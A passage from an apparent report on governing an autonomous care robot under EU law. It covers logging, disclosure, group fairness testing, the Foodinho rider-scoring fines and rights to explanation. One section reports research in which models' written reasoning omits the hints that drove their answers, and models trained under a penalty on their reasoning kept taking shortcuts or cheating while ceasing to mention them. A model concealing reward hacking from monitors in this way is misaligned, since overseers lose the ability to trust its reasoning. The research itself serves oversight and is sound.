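Limiting the care robot's access makes accidents rarer, but when one happens, someone has to find out what the robot did. The European Parliament's 2017 resolution therefore asked that it always be possible to reduce a system's computations to a form people can understand, and that advanced robots have a "black box" that records their actions and logic. Its annex adds that investigators should have access to a robot's source code, input data and construction details after an accident.

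The black box comes from aviation, where flight recorders store altitude, speed and the pilots' voices so that investigators can work out why an aircraft crashed. Parliament's version would have had to do more, because a record of a machine's "logic" is already an explanation. Alan Winfield, who had defended Parliament's code, made a more modest proposal in the same year with Marina Jirotka of Oxford University. Their "ethical black box" would continuously record a robot's sensor readings and internal states, which investigators would then use to explain what happened.

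### Four meanings of transparency

Parliament put several different demands under the heading of transparency. The table separates four of them.

| Meaning | In the care robot | What more autonomy changes |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The person answering the emergency line learns that the caller is a machine | Little, unless the robot contacts people its designers did not expect |
| Recording | The city can see which data the planner read before it moved a client down the list | Adds steps and spreads them over more systems |
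| Understanding | A carer can find out why missed pills counted for more than a recent fall | Makes each result depend on many earlier choices |
| Prediction | The company knows what the planner will do if a client stops answering | Multiplies the possible courses of action |

The planner's behaviour is hardest to predict over long chains of action. If it can choose among five tools at each step, a three-step task can take 125 different routes, and a 20-step task about 95 trillion. The company could test all 125, but no test programme could cover every route through the longer task. The company can still predict limits on what the planner can do. For example, if the planner has no tool for changing a dose of medicine, no route can end with a changed dose.

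Predicting an agent's limits requires a complete list of what it can reach, and many organisations do not seem to have one. Russo and Choi (2026), in *Governing agentic AI*, looked at reports that 31 organisations had filed under the Hiroshima Process, a voluntary code of conduct that began in the G7. Of the 26 that build or use agents, 20 described specific ways of identifying risks, but only eight described assessments that covered the agent's tools, data, memory and connections as well as its model. One of the firms that examined each tool's connections was a micro-enterprise, so size alone does not explain the difference.

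Tools make recording harder because they bring in information that the company does not control. If the planner reads a pharmacy's web page and the pharmacy later changes it, a log that holds only the address does not preserve what the planner read. When several agents work together, each may keep its own log, with its own clock and its own identifier for the client. An investigator who wants to know which agent first misread a prescription then has to match the entries by hand.

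Decisions are also harder to trace when a system keeps learning after its release, because the version that ranked a client in March may no longer exist in June. Even the same version may give a different answer when the task is run again, as happened in Anthropic's re-runs, because language models usually generate text partly at random. Showing what a system did in a particular case therefore requires a record made at the time, since re-runs can only show what it tends to do.

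### How small gaps add up

Suppose the software records each step of a task correctly with probability p, and errors are independent. The chance that the record of n steps contains no errors is pⁿ. For a 200-step task with p = 0.99, this is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. To have a 95% chance of a record with no errors, the company needs p = 0.95^(1/200), or about 99.97%, which is about one error in 3,900 entries.

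The 13% figure looks worse than it is. On average, only two of the 200 entries are faulty, and if ten of the steps affected a client's place in the ranking, the chance that all ten entries are right is about 90%. But nobody knows beforehand which ten will matter. Errors are also rarely independent. A lost Wi-Fi connection may wipe out 30 entries in a row and leave the next five tasks complete. More tasks would then have perfect records than the formula predicts, but the damaged records would have larger gaps.

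Ordinary software can come close to 99.97% if it writes each entry when a tool runs. A language model that summarises its own work afterwards is much less dependable. Numbering the entries also helps, because a missing step then leaves a visible gap. An investigator can work around a visible gap, but may be misled by an incomplete record that looks complete.

### What the law requires in a log

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. How much they must record depends on the system's purpose. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help both the provider and the deployer monitor the system (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*).

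The AI Act sets a minimum list of what logs must record only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who checked the result. For other systems, the Act does not specify which data to record, according to appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*. The institute connects Article 12 with practices many engineers already follow, such as numbering each run, tracking data versions and watching for drift, meaning changes in the inputs that can make a model less accurate.

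In a more detailed, non-binding guide, Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) suggests giving every record a unique identifier and noting who or what logged the event, in what context and for what purpose. It also recommends protecting logs against unauthorised changes, since they may serve as evidence in court. When the agency revised the guide in December 2025, the European standards on logging were still drafts.

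Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, limits and foreseeable risks and, where relevant, explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs. This helps the city's care service but gives the client nothing directly, and Article 13 does not cover what reasons the city owes the client.

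The provider (under Article 19) and the deployer (under Article 26) must each keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The company and the city should therefore settle in their contract who stores which logs. Article 19 does not cover the records of the planner's language model supplier, because that supplier is not the provider of the ranking system. If the company needs those records after an accident, it has to secure access by contract too.

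The Machinery Regulation gives manufacturers recording duties of their own:

- The machine must collect evidence of changes to its software or settings, whether or not somebody was entitled to make them.
- A log of interventions and of new versions of safety software must remain available for five years after each upload.
- If software with self-evolving behaviour keeps people safe, the machine must record data on its safety-related decisions and retain them for a year.

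The five-year log and the safety data serve only to show the authorities, on request, that the machine meets the rules. A client who wants to know why the robot's arm moved has no right to see them under this regulation. The AI Act's logging rules will apply alongside these duties once the Commission has written them into machinery law.

### Telling people that they face a machine

Article 50 sets a separate disclosure rule, which also covers systems outside the high-risk group. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, confirms that the AI Omnibus generally left the rule's starting date of 2 August 2026 in place. The Commission has since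 published guidelines on the duty, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

A client can see that the care robot is a robot, but the person on the emergency line hears only a voice that may sound human, so the robot should identify itself in its first sentence. A client with dementia may forget after an hour that the voice they hear in the dark is a machine's. A single notice at the start might satisfy the wording of Article 50, but a considerate designer would have the robot repeat it.

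If the robot infers emotions from people's voices or faces, the city must also inform everyone exposed to the system, including the visiting neighbour. Fear counts as an emotion, but pain and tiredness are physical states, so detecting them does not trigger this duty.

Developers still had work to do before these rules began to apply. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. Platforms for building agents generally left disclosure to the businesses using them. This may be right under the AI Act, because a business that puts such an agent into service under its own name can itself be the provider.

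Many agents are also hard to recognise on the web. Six identified themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser does, while seven published stable details that a website could check. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that a site could verify where they came from. Article 50 protects people who interact directly with a system. It is doubtful that this includes a pharmacist who receives a completed web form, though the pharmacist still has good reason to want to know whether a patient or an AI agent ordered the pills.

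The index also shows how much users can learn about an agent's actions. Ten agents provided detailed traces with visible reasoning, and six showed only summarised reasoning. Twelve either offered no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit. Developers published even less about safety. Of 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact, 135 were empty. Nine agents had capability test scores, but only four had safety documentation for the agent itself, not just its underlying model.

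The gaps were largest where autonomy was high. Information was missing for 44% of the safety entries on chat agents, which usually wait for the user's next message. The share was 60% for browser agents, which often run without a pause once started, and 66% for business platforms. The index includes only five browser agents, so this is weak evidence of a general rule. Staufer and colleagues also relied on public information and did not test the agents, so a missing entry may mean that a developer has a safeguard it has not written about. Only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments. Even if undisclosed safeguards exist, a city choosing an agent can only compare what developers tell it.

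### A log for the care robot

Suppose the weekly ranking moves a client from 40th place to 400th, and her son asks the city why. The table shows what the log would need to contain, though the periods in it are invented.

| Part of the log | Content | Who can open it | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Time, task number, client's code, old and new place | Planners of visits | One year |
| Inputs | Values used, such as "no missed dose in 21 days", and their source | Planners of visits and the client's nurse | One year |
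| Versions | Model, instructions, ranking rules and tools in use | The company's engineers and the city's auditor | As long as a decision made with them is on file; five years for safety software |
| Tool calls | Tool, request, answer and any error | Engineers, for a named case and with the city's permission | Six months |
| Approvals | Who approved what, when, and the exact text on the screen | The city's complaints officer | One year |
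| Stops and faults | Use of the stop button, lost connections, missing entries | Engineers and the city | One year |

Every tool call, approval and message in the log carries the task number, including those that pass through other firms' systems, so an investigator can collect all the steps of a task with one search.

The robot deletes its medicine record after 90 days, but the client may challenge a ranking for a year. The log's inputs therefore include only the few values that the ranking used, not the whole record. If a tool's answer affected the ranking, the software copies that answer into the inputs, where it is kept longer than the other tool calls.

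The company can easily record that the planner used a certain model in October, but old versions are hard to preserve, and the record helps less if the supplier has withdrawn that model by spring. The company can ask the supplier for continued access, or at least keep the results of its own tests on each version.

The planner should have no permission to write or delete log entries. Ordinary software around it writes the log and gives each entry a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the entry's content and the previous fingerprint. Changing an old entry therefore changes its fingerprint and every later one. If the city receives the latest fingerprint every day, the company cannot rewrite the record after an accident without being detected.

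Engineers can keep an unchangeable log and still meet the duty to erase data. They encrypt each client's values under a separate key and calculate the fingerprints from the encrypted text. When the city has to erase a client's data, it destroys the key, which leaves the chain intact but makes that client's entries unreadable.

The system also needs to record who opens which log entries and why, to discourage carers from looking up a neighbour. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the EU's Court of Justice held that customers can learn when and why staff consulted their data, but can learn the employees' names only if they need them to exercise their rights. Carers also have an interest in what is logged, because a record of how quickly each of them approves requests could be used to monitor them.

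### How much detail to keep

A fuller log makes it easier to reconstruct a decision, but it also records more of the client's private life. The AI Act does not resolve this conflict. Its six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless data protection law provides otherwise, but the GDPR sets no fixed retention periods. The company and the city therefore have to decide for themselves and write down their reasons.

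Designers could record only the time, the result and the system version for each event. This suits a machine in a bedroom, because burglars, insurers and quarrelling relatives cannot obtain details that were never recorded, and a visiting neighbour does not appear in the log. But a son who asks about his mother's ranking would learn that she fell 360 places but not why.

At the other extreme, the robot could store everything, including images, sound, every request to the language model and the model's written reasoning. The best argument for this is that designers cannot foresee which details will matter. In the earlier example, the planner began using late pharmacy refills to rank clients, which nobody had planned. A log with fixed fields for falls and missed pills would omit the refill dates, but the full text sent to the model would include them. Text also takes little space. If 1,000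 robots each make 500 one-kilobyte entries a day, six months of logs fill about 90 gigabytes. Video recorded around the clock at one gigabyte an hour would produce 24,000 gigabytes a day, and a breach of the server would expose footage from 1,000 homes.

The structured log in the table lies between these settings, and it is the best basis for the care robot if the company adds a short buffer. The robot already keeps the text of conversations for 24 hours. The software can save the relevant part of that text before deletion if a fall alarm goes off, if somebody presses stop, or if a client moves more than 100 places in the ranking. Recorders in cars work in a similar way, keeping the last few seconds before a crash. The buffer would miss slow harm, such as a client losing one place a week for a year, so somebody also has to review the structured log for trends.

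The company should also check the structured log's accuracy by comparing a small sample of entries with the full text. As a statistical rule of thumb, if n independent checks find no error, the true error rate is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence). To confirm the error rate of one in 3,900 from the 200-step example, the company would have to check nearly 12,000 entries and find no errors.

### Does a model's written reasoning show its real reasons?

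Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text looks like the "logic" that Parliament wanted in the black box, but whether it belongs there depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what actually produced the answer.

Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave two models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In the rest, a reader would have found a plausible argument that didn't mention the hint.

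Training can widen the gap between a system's written reasoning and what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task properly) also affected the written reasoning. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts rose in step with those signs, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common.

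In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty was the cause. Dragan and Popa (2026) use the case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to explain why Google avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had found the same pattern in 2025, when a model under such a penalty kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

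Other evidence supports the use of written reasoning. A hint about a multiple-choice question is so simple that a model can use it without writing anything down. Emmons, Jenner, Elson and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied harder tasks in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). When a model needed the written steps to solve a problem, it could hide what it was doing only with substantial help from the researchers. The written reasoning behind a 20-step plan may therefore reveal more than the reasoning behind a single answer.

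Models also differ in how far they can shape their reasoning when instructed to. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, which nobody noticed at its release because the relevant benchmark did not exist yet. The company therefore cannot assume that a finding about one model will hold for its planner after the next update.

The care robot's written reasoning is worth keeping for the 24 hours of the buffer because it can alert an investigator to a problem. However, a problem may exist even if the reasoning looks sound. A better check is to change an input and run the ranking again. The company could first run the unchanged ranking several times to measure how much it varies by chance, then remove all refill dates and see which clients move. If many clients move by more than chance would explain, and the written reasons never mention refills, the reasons are incomplete.

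### Should a system that nobody can trace make serious decisions?

Some people accept opacity as a consequence of capability and think good test results should be enough. The philosopher Alex John London made this case for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades on evidence that it worked, before anyone knew how. London argued that demanding explanations could make medical decisions less accurate, and that careful testing protects patients better. Human experts' decisions are not very traceable either. An experienced nurse may sense that a client is unwell and find a reason afterwards.

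Others want to keep untraceable systems out of consequential decisions altogether. In 2017 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, said that public agencies in areas such as health care and welfare should stop using "black box" systems. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued against the idea that opaque models are more accurate. On data with meaningful variables, such as age or number of previous falls, simple models that people can read often perform about as well as complex ones.

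The comparison with aspirin works less well for agents, because a planner changes with every update and meets new situations daily, while a tablet stays the same. By the rule of thumb above, showing that a planner makes a dangerous mistake in fewer than one task in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests with no such mistake, and a major update means starting again. Testing also requires knowing the right answer. If a client waits nine days for a visit and then falls, nobody can observe whether an earlier visit would have prevented the fall.

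Rudin's argument also has limits. Her evidence concerns predictions from tables of data, which fits the weekly ranking. But no readable model of that kind can hold a conversation or plan a series of errands, so systems capable of those tasks may have to be opaque. A complete trace also does not make a decision good, since the city could trace every step of a ranking that neglects people who live alone.

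Three kinds of evidence would do much to settle the dispute. Researchers could run a readable ranking system and an opaque one on the same clients, and count how many urgent cases each ranks too low. They could also plant known faults in a system, then give one group of investigators the full log and another only the test results. If both groups found the faults equally often, the case for tracing would be much weaker. Regulators could compare developers' tests with later incidents to see whether good results before release predict safe use.

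Until such evidence exists, it is sensible to decide which systems must be traceable by how soon and how clearly people discover their mistakes. A carer who answers a fall alarm knows within minutes whether it was false, so the company can judge the fall detector largely by its results, provided it also checks for missed falls. People may never discover a mistake in the ranking, so the city should insist on a ranking that its staff can trace. The company can build one by letting a simple scoring rule set the order while the language model handles the conversation.

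Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to disclose that people are dealing with AI, and deployers have had to inform people about emotion recognition. From 20 January 2027, manufacturers must meet the Machinery Regulation's recording duties. From 2 December 2027, the AI Act's rules on logs and instructions will bind the provider of the care robot's ranking, and its rule on keeping logs will also bind the city. The exemption for systems already on the market applies to these AI Act rules too. No EU law contains Parliament's general demand that people always be able to understand a system's computations, so that part of the 2017 resolution remains voluntary.

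## Testing for fair treatment

A log can show why one client dropped from 40th place to 400th, but finding out whether this happens more often to people like her requires comparing groups of clients. The 2017 Charter gives little guidance on this because it never defined "fair treatment". The European Parliament came closest to a definition in the code for engineers, whose principle of justice concerns the fair distribution of robotics' benefits and the affordability of home-care robots. A city that gave every client a free robot would satisfy this principle even if the robots understood only some clients.

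### Three legal meanings of fairness

Fairness is a basic GDPR principle for all processing of personal data. The EDPB interprets it as prohibiting processing that is unjustifiably harmful, unlawfully discriminatory, unexpected or misleading for the person concerned. Processing can therefore be unfair even if it treats everybody alike. If the care robot secretly counted how often clients lose their temper and used the number in the ranking, it would treat all 1,000 of them unfairly.

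In non-discrimination law, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than others because of a protected characteristic, such as ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral-looking rule that puts people with that characteristic at a particular disadvantage, even unintentionally, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A ranking that subtracts points for a foreign surname discriminates directly, while one that relies on spoken answers may discriminate indirectly if the robot understands people with a foreign accent less well. The city could argue that speaking is the easiest way for frail clients to report pain, but that defence fails if a large button would work equally well for everyone.

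EU directives forbid ethnic discrimination in health care, social protection and services, but the directive on disability, age, religion and sexual orientation covers only work. In those other areas, a client whose speech is slurred after a stroke has to rely mainly on national law.

The AI Act addresses fairness through rules on data. Article 10 requires the provider of a high-risk system to examine its training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The provider must also take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases, and identify gaps in the data (EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 10*). Lawmakers were especially concerned about systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. For example, a client low on the care robot's list gets fewer visits, so carers record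 fewer problems, and the robot may treat the short record as a sign of good health when it next ranks clients.

Article 10 does not set a maximum gap between groups. A handwritten scoring rule can be just as unfair as a trained model, but if the company uses one, the article applies only to the testing data.

### Testing the ranking by group

The company should first name the specific harm, because "bias" in general cannot be measured. In the ranking, the harm is that a client who urgently needs a visit waits too long. A robot that chats less fluently with some clients causes a different harm, which needs its own test.

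The company next chooses which groups to compare. It can draw on the law, which covers groups such as ethnic minorities and disabled people, and on what it knows about the machine. In this invented test, the microphones handle the speech of 800 clients well and that of 200 badly, because of strokes, breathing trouble or accents. Treating the 200 as one group is useful for finding a technical fault but may not be enough to prove discrimination. In a 2017 case about a Danish lender, the EU's Court of Justice held that indirect ethnic discrimination requires a disadvantage for a particular ethnic group. The company therefore also has to look at smaller groups within the 200, which are harder to measure.

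The ranking can miss an urgent client or send a carer to somebody who is fine. Missing an urgent client is worse, because that client may die, whereas a needless visit wastes an hour. The company therefore measures the share of urgent clients whom the robot ranks high enough for a visit within two days. Nurses have to decide who is urgent without seeing the ranking, and they must assess everybody or a random sample. If they assessed only the clients at the top of the list, they would never find the ones it had missed.

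Suppose that 10% of each group urgently need a visit.

| Clients' speech | Clients | Urgent cases | Found | Share found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handled well | 800 | 80 | 72 | 90% | 81–95% |
| Handled badly | 200 | 20 | 14 | 70% | 48–85% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 86 | 86% | 78–91% |

The overall rate of 86% does not show that the robot misses 10% of urgent clients in the larger group and 30% in the smaller one.

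The last column gives Wilson intervals, which show the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. If p is the share found, n the number of urgent cases and z = 1.96, the interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

The true gap between the two groups could be anything from about 2 to 42 percentage points, so the test is too small to show how much worse the ranking serves the 200. The groups' intervals overlap between 81% and 85%, but that does not show that the groups fare equally well. If they did, a split this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, which compares the two groups directly. That result is a warning, but a company that compares ten groups has roughly a one-in-four chance of getting at least one such warning by luck. To estimate the smaller group's rate to within five points, the company would need about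 320 urgent cases, or 16 weeks of data if the cases kept coming from different clients.

In the meantime, the city could have a carer telephone the clients whom the robot often asks to repeat themselves. This would cost little and do no harm even if the gap turned out to be small.

Engineers can look for the cause by typing in what a sample of clients actually said and running the ranking again. If it now finds about 90% of urgent cases in both groups, speech recognition errors caused the gap. If the smaller group stays at 70%, the cause is something else, perhaps the record of past visits.

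The correction should match the cause. If the robot mishears answers, better microphones, training on speech from stroke patients or a set of large buttons would help. Giving all 200 clients extra points would be quicker, but it would push others down the list without improving the robot's speech recognition. If the company defined the group by ethnic origin, extra points would also be unequal treatment and need their own legal justification. Since the number of visits is limited, the company must check after any correction that it has not moved the missed cases to the other group.

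After release, the company should repeat the test regularly and after every update. Clients change as well as software, and a stroke can suddenly move someone from the larger group to the smaller one. The company should also test again whenever an autonomous planner starts using a new input, even if nobody has changed the software. When the planner in the earlier example began using late pharmacy refills, it may also have begun to rank people by how far they live from a pharmacy, without anyone intending it.

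### Why fairness measures conflict

Both groups in the test had the same base rate, meaning the share of clients who urgently need a visit. Suppose instead that the base rate is 10% among the 800 and 20% among the 200, many of whom have had strokes. There are three reasonable demands on the ranking:

- It should find the same share of urgent clients in each group (s).
- A high place should mean the same in each group, so the same share of highly ranked clients should really be urgent (v).
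- Clients who are not urgent should be equally likely in each group to get a high place by mistake (f).

For a base rate p, simple counting gives

f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × s.

If s and v are the same in both groups but the base rate p differs, f must differ too. Suppose s is 90% and v is 60%. Among the 800, the robot finds 72 of 80 urgent clients and wrongly gives 48 of the other 720 a high place (6.7%). Among the 200, it finds 36 of 40 and wrongly gives 24 of the other 160 a high place (15%). The company can equalise f only by letting s or v differ. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the ranking never gives anyone a high place by mistake.

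The best-known dispute of this kind began in 2016 over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica showed that the program wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk much more often than white ones. The program's maker replied that a given score corresponded to about the same risk in both groups. Both findings could be true because the two groups had different recorded rates of reoffending.

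None of the three bodies of law specifies which measure to use, so the company has to choose one and give its reasons. For the care robot, the share of urgent clients the robot finds should come first, because missing them does the most harm. The company should also question the base rates. If carers visit one group less often and so record fewer of its falls, that group's need will look smaller than it is.

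Better speech recognition could improve all three measures at once for the 200 clients, even if their results never exactly matched those of the 800. The conflict between the measures therefore doesn't justify leaving the microphones as they are.

### Sensitive data as a tool against bias

The company can group clients by how often the robot mishears them without knowing anyone's ethnic origin. But to test whether the ranking disadvantages an ethnic minority, it has to know who belongs to that minority. The GDPR prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, health and several other sensitive matters unless an exception applies. Age and sex are not on that list, so the company can compare old and young clients more easily. The city already holds health data for care, but that purpose does not automatically cover testing a product.

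Guesses of ethnic origin based on surnames are often wrong, and they are still subject to the rules on sensitive data. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly have the same protection as data that reveal it directly.

An exception in Article 10(5) of the original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The city could not use it as a deployer, nor could the maker of an ordinary chatbot. In the AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council replaced this exception with Article 4a, which also covers deployers of high-risk systems and the providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The new exception has been available since summer 2026, well before the duty to examine data begins, so that providers can prepare.

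Everyone who uses the exception must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical limits prevent reuse of the data, and strong security measures, including pseudonymisation, protect them.
- Only authorised people bound by confidentiality can open the data, and the organisation documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
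- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

The ban on sharing complicates testing of the care robot, because the city has the data about its clients but only the company can repair the ranking. It is unclear whether the company counts as an "other party" when it works on the city's instructions. The safest solution is for the company to give the city a testing program and receive only the error rates for each group. Even these rates can reveal information about individuals if a group contains only three people, so the city should not report results for very small groups.

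Deletion also makes repeated testing harder. The city has to delete its list of clients' ethnic origins after correcting the bias, but it needs a new list to test an update six months later. It could ask a fresh sample of clients each time, but answers would have to be voluntary, and the clients who decline may differ from those who reply.

The lawmakers justify widening the exception by arguing that finding bias is a substantial public interest and that providers are not the only source of bias. A deployer can cause bias by how it uses a system, and systems outside the high-risk group can also disadvantage people. Their example is a tool that scores applications for public permits and could shut some groups out of public services. In its original proposal, the Commission also presented the change as a way to ease compliance with data protection law (IPEX).

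The EU's data protection bodies were more cautious, recommending in January 2026 that such processing remain subject to strict necessity, clear limits and robust safeguards, according to the National Law Review. The final text requires strict necessity from everyone, but it still allows far more organisations to hold lists of people's ethnic origins or illnesses, and any such list can leak or be misused for another purpose. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that Article 4a does not oblige anyone to look for bias. An organisation can therefore leave its system untested unless another rule requires a test.

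Widening the exception was right for a deployer like the city, because only the city sees which clients were harmed while they waited. The case is much weaker for a music app maker, which would struggle to show that a biased playlist affects anyone's health or fundamental rights.

### How Glovo's Italian company ranked its riders

Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the Spanish delivery platform Glovo, used a score to decide which riders could book shifts first. Good shifts were scarce, like the care service's visits. Italy's data protection authority has fined the company twice for how it handled riders' data.

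The authority issued its first order on 10 June 2021 and fined Foodinho €2.6 million. About 19,000 people were riding for the company in Italy at the time, the Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021) reported. Garante Privacy's *Abstract of Italian SA’s order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l* explains that the company had not told riders that software scored them and assigned their orders. This breached the GDPR's fairness principle and its transparency rules, because employers owe their workers that information. The systems also breached Article 25 by collecting all the data about each order and letting many operators see that data together. Any operator could open riders' chats and emails directly.

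Feedback from customers and retailers made up 20% of a Foodinho rider's score and could lower it, according to Portolano Cavallo's *Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence*. The authority ordered Foodinho to check regularly that its algorithms were fair and accurate. Foodinho also had to prevent discriminatory use of feedback, and to check this again whenever it changed how feedback affected the score.

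A second investigation followed the death of a rider in a road accident in Florence in October 2022, during a delivery. Two days later, the platform sent an automatic message to his account about its deactivation. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) describes the scoring in detail. The "excellence score" covered a rider's last 28 days of use and gave recent days more weight. It had four parts, whose weights varied by city. In Florence they were:

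| Part of the score | Weight |
|---|---|
| Orders delivered | 45% |
| Customers' ratings | 33% |
| Work in high-demand hours, usually Saturday and Sunday evenings | 17% |
| Booked shifts for which the rider did not check in | 5% |

The software then rescaled riders' results within each city. If the lowest score in a city was 4 and the highest was 5, these became 0 and 5, and a rider with 4.2 ended up with 1. A small difference in customers' ratings could become a large difference in rank.

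Riders with higher scores could book shifts before the others, at four in the afternoon on Mondays and Thursdays. This left riders with low scores fewer chances to work. Foodinho argued that everyone was free to choose shifts, but its records showed fully booked shifts every day in Rome and Milan. A second algorithm assigned orders within each shift, using the rider's vehicle, position and phone battery, and the distances involved.

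Foodinho said the score could not discriminate because it took no account, even indirectly, of sex, age, ethnic origin or similar characteristics. The authority disagreed. Customers' ratings can reflect how they perceive a rider, and measures of delivery performance can disadvantage riders because of their age, sex or health. In November 2023, a court in Palermo had already found three of the score's four parts discriminatory: orders delivered, high-demand hours and missed check-ins. For example, a rider who is too ill to work long shifts loses points, even though the rule doesn't mention illness.

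The authority considered the risk evident from how the score worked. Comparing scores by group would have shown how large the effect was, and Foodinho could have done this at any time after the 2021 order.

The investigators also found a design fault under Article 25. The system gave every Italian rider an additional "rating" that belonged to a business model Glovo did not use in Italy. The rating had been left in place, with the same value of 4.5 for everyone since 2021. Foodinho learned of this only during the inspection.

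Riders had little chance of a proper review. They could complain about their ratings in general, but could not see which customer or order a rating came from. Foodinho submitted an expert report to prove that humans were involved. The experts counted 198 manual changes in a week nationwide, which the authority thought far too few for a company with 36,545 active riders. To show that people deactivated accounts, the experts had searched only for records containing an operator's email address, so they could not have found accounts the system had closed by itself.

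The second fine was €5 million. The authority treated Foodinho's failure to make significant changes after the first order as an aggravating factor. It again demanded checks on accuracy and on discriminatory feedback, and told the company to let trained staff overrule the algorithm. It also banned the use of riders' facial recognition data. The authority fined Foodinho both times as the controller, although its Spanish parent owned and ran the platform.

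Foodinho appealed against the 2021 fine. In 2022 a Milan court annulled it because it was 7.29% of the company's turnover, and the court read the GDPR as capping fines at 4%. Resta (2023) explains in *Sanzioni privacy e poteri del giudice* that the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, corrected this reading in September 2023. The ordinary maximum for such breaches is €20 million, and the 4% limit applies only to companies large enough for 4% of turnover to exceed that amount. The court also held that judges can reduce a fine instead of annulling it, and sent the case back for a new decision. Foodinho could also appeal against the 2024 fine, or settle by paying half.

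Four riders later sued Foodinho in Milan for recognition as employees and for back pay. In January 2026 its general manager told the court that, starting in May 2025, the company had deleted its historical shift data on its privacy officer's instructions (LaPresse, 2026). Foodinho said it could not produce the records the judge had asked for because it had abolished the incentive system and the data no longer existed. Data needed for legal claims are exempt from erasure, so before the care service retires a ranking, it should decide which records a client might still need to show unfair treatment.

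The GDPR's fairness principle has bound controllers, including the city, since 25 May 2018. The ban on ethnic discrimination in services is older and binds the city through national law, while protection for disabled clients depends largely on the country. Article 10 of the AI Act will bind the provider of the care robot's ranking from 2 December 2027, subject to the exemption for systems already on the market. Article 4a permits the use of sensitive data but does not require testing. The Charter's promise of fair treatment remains voluntary.

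## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

Comparing groups can show that the ranking fails clients with slurred speech, but a client who drops from 40th place to 400th wants to know why. The 2017 licence said designers should provide tools that help explain a robot's behaviour, but it gave the client no right to an explanation. EU law now gives her that right, mostly against the organisation that uses the robot.

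### What a client may ask for

| Rule | When it applies | What the client should learn |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | When the robot collects her data, or within a month if the city gets them elsewhere | That a machine takes certain decisions, the logic involved and the likely consequences |
| GDPR, Article 15 | When she asks; the city normally has a month to answer | The same, with a copy of her data |
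| AI Act, Article 26 | When the city uses a listed high-risk system to make or help make decisions about her | That it does so |
| AI Act, Article 86 | When she asks, after a decision that seriously affects her | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements |

The city owes all of this because it is the controller under the GDPR and the deployer under the AI Act. Its GDPR duty to explain the logic is certain only when a machine decides alone. However, the law firm Arthur Cox notes that a score can itself count as the decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it.

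Article 86 also covers decisions that a human makes with a system's help. According to the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can use the right only if they consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects the GDPR to limit its practical effect. It could still matter a good deal for the care robot. If a member of staff really reconsiders every place in the ranking, the GDPR's duty to explain the logic may no longer apply, and Article 86 would then be the client's main way to get an explanation.

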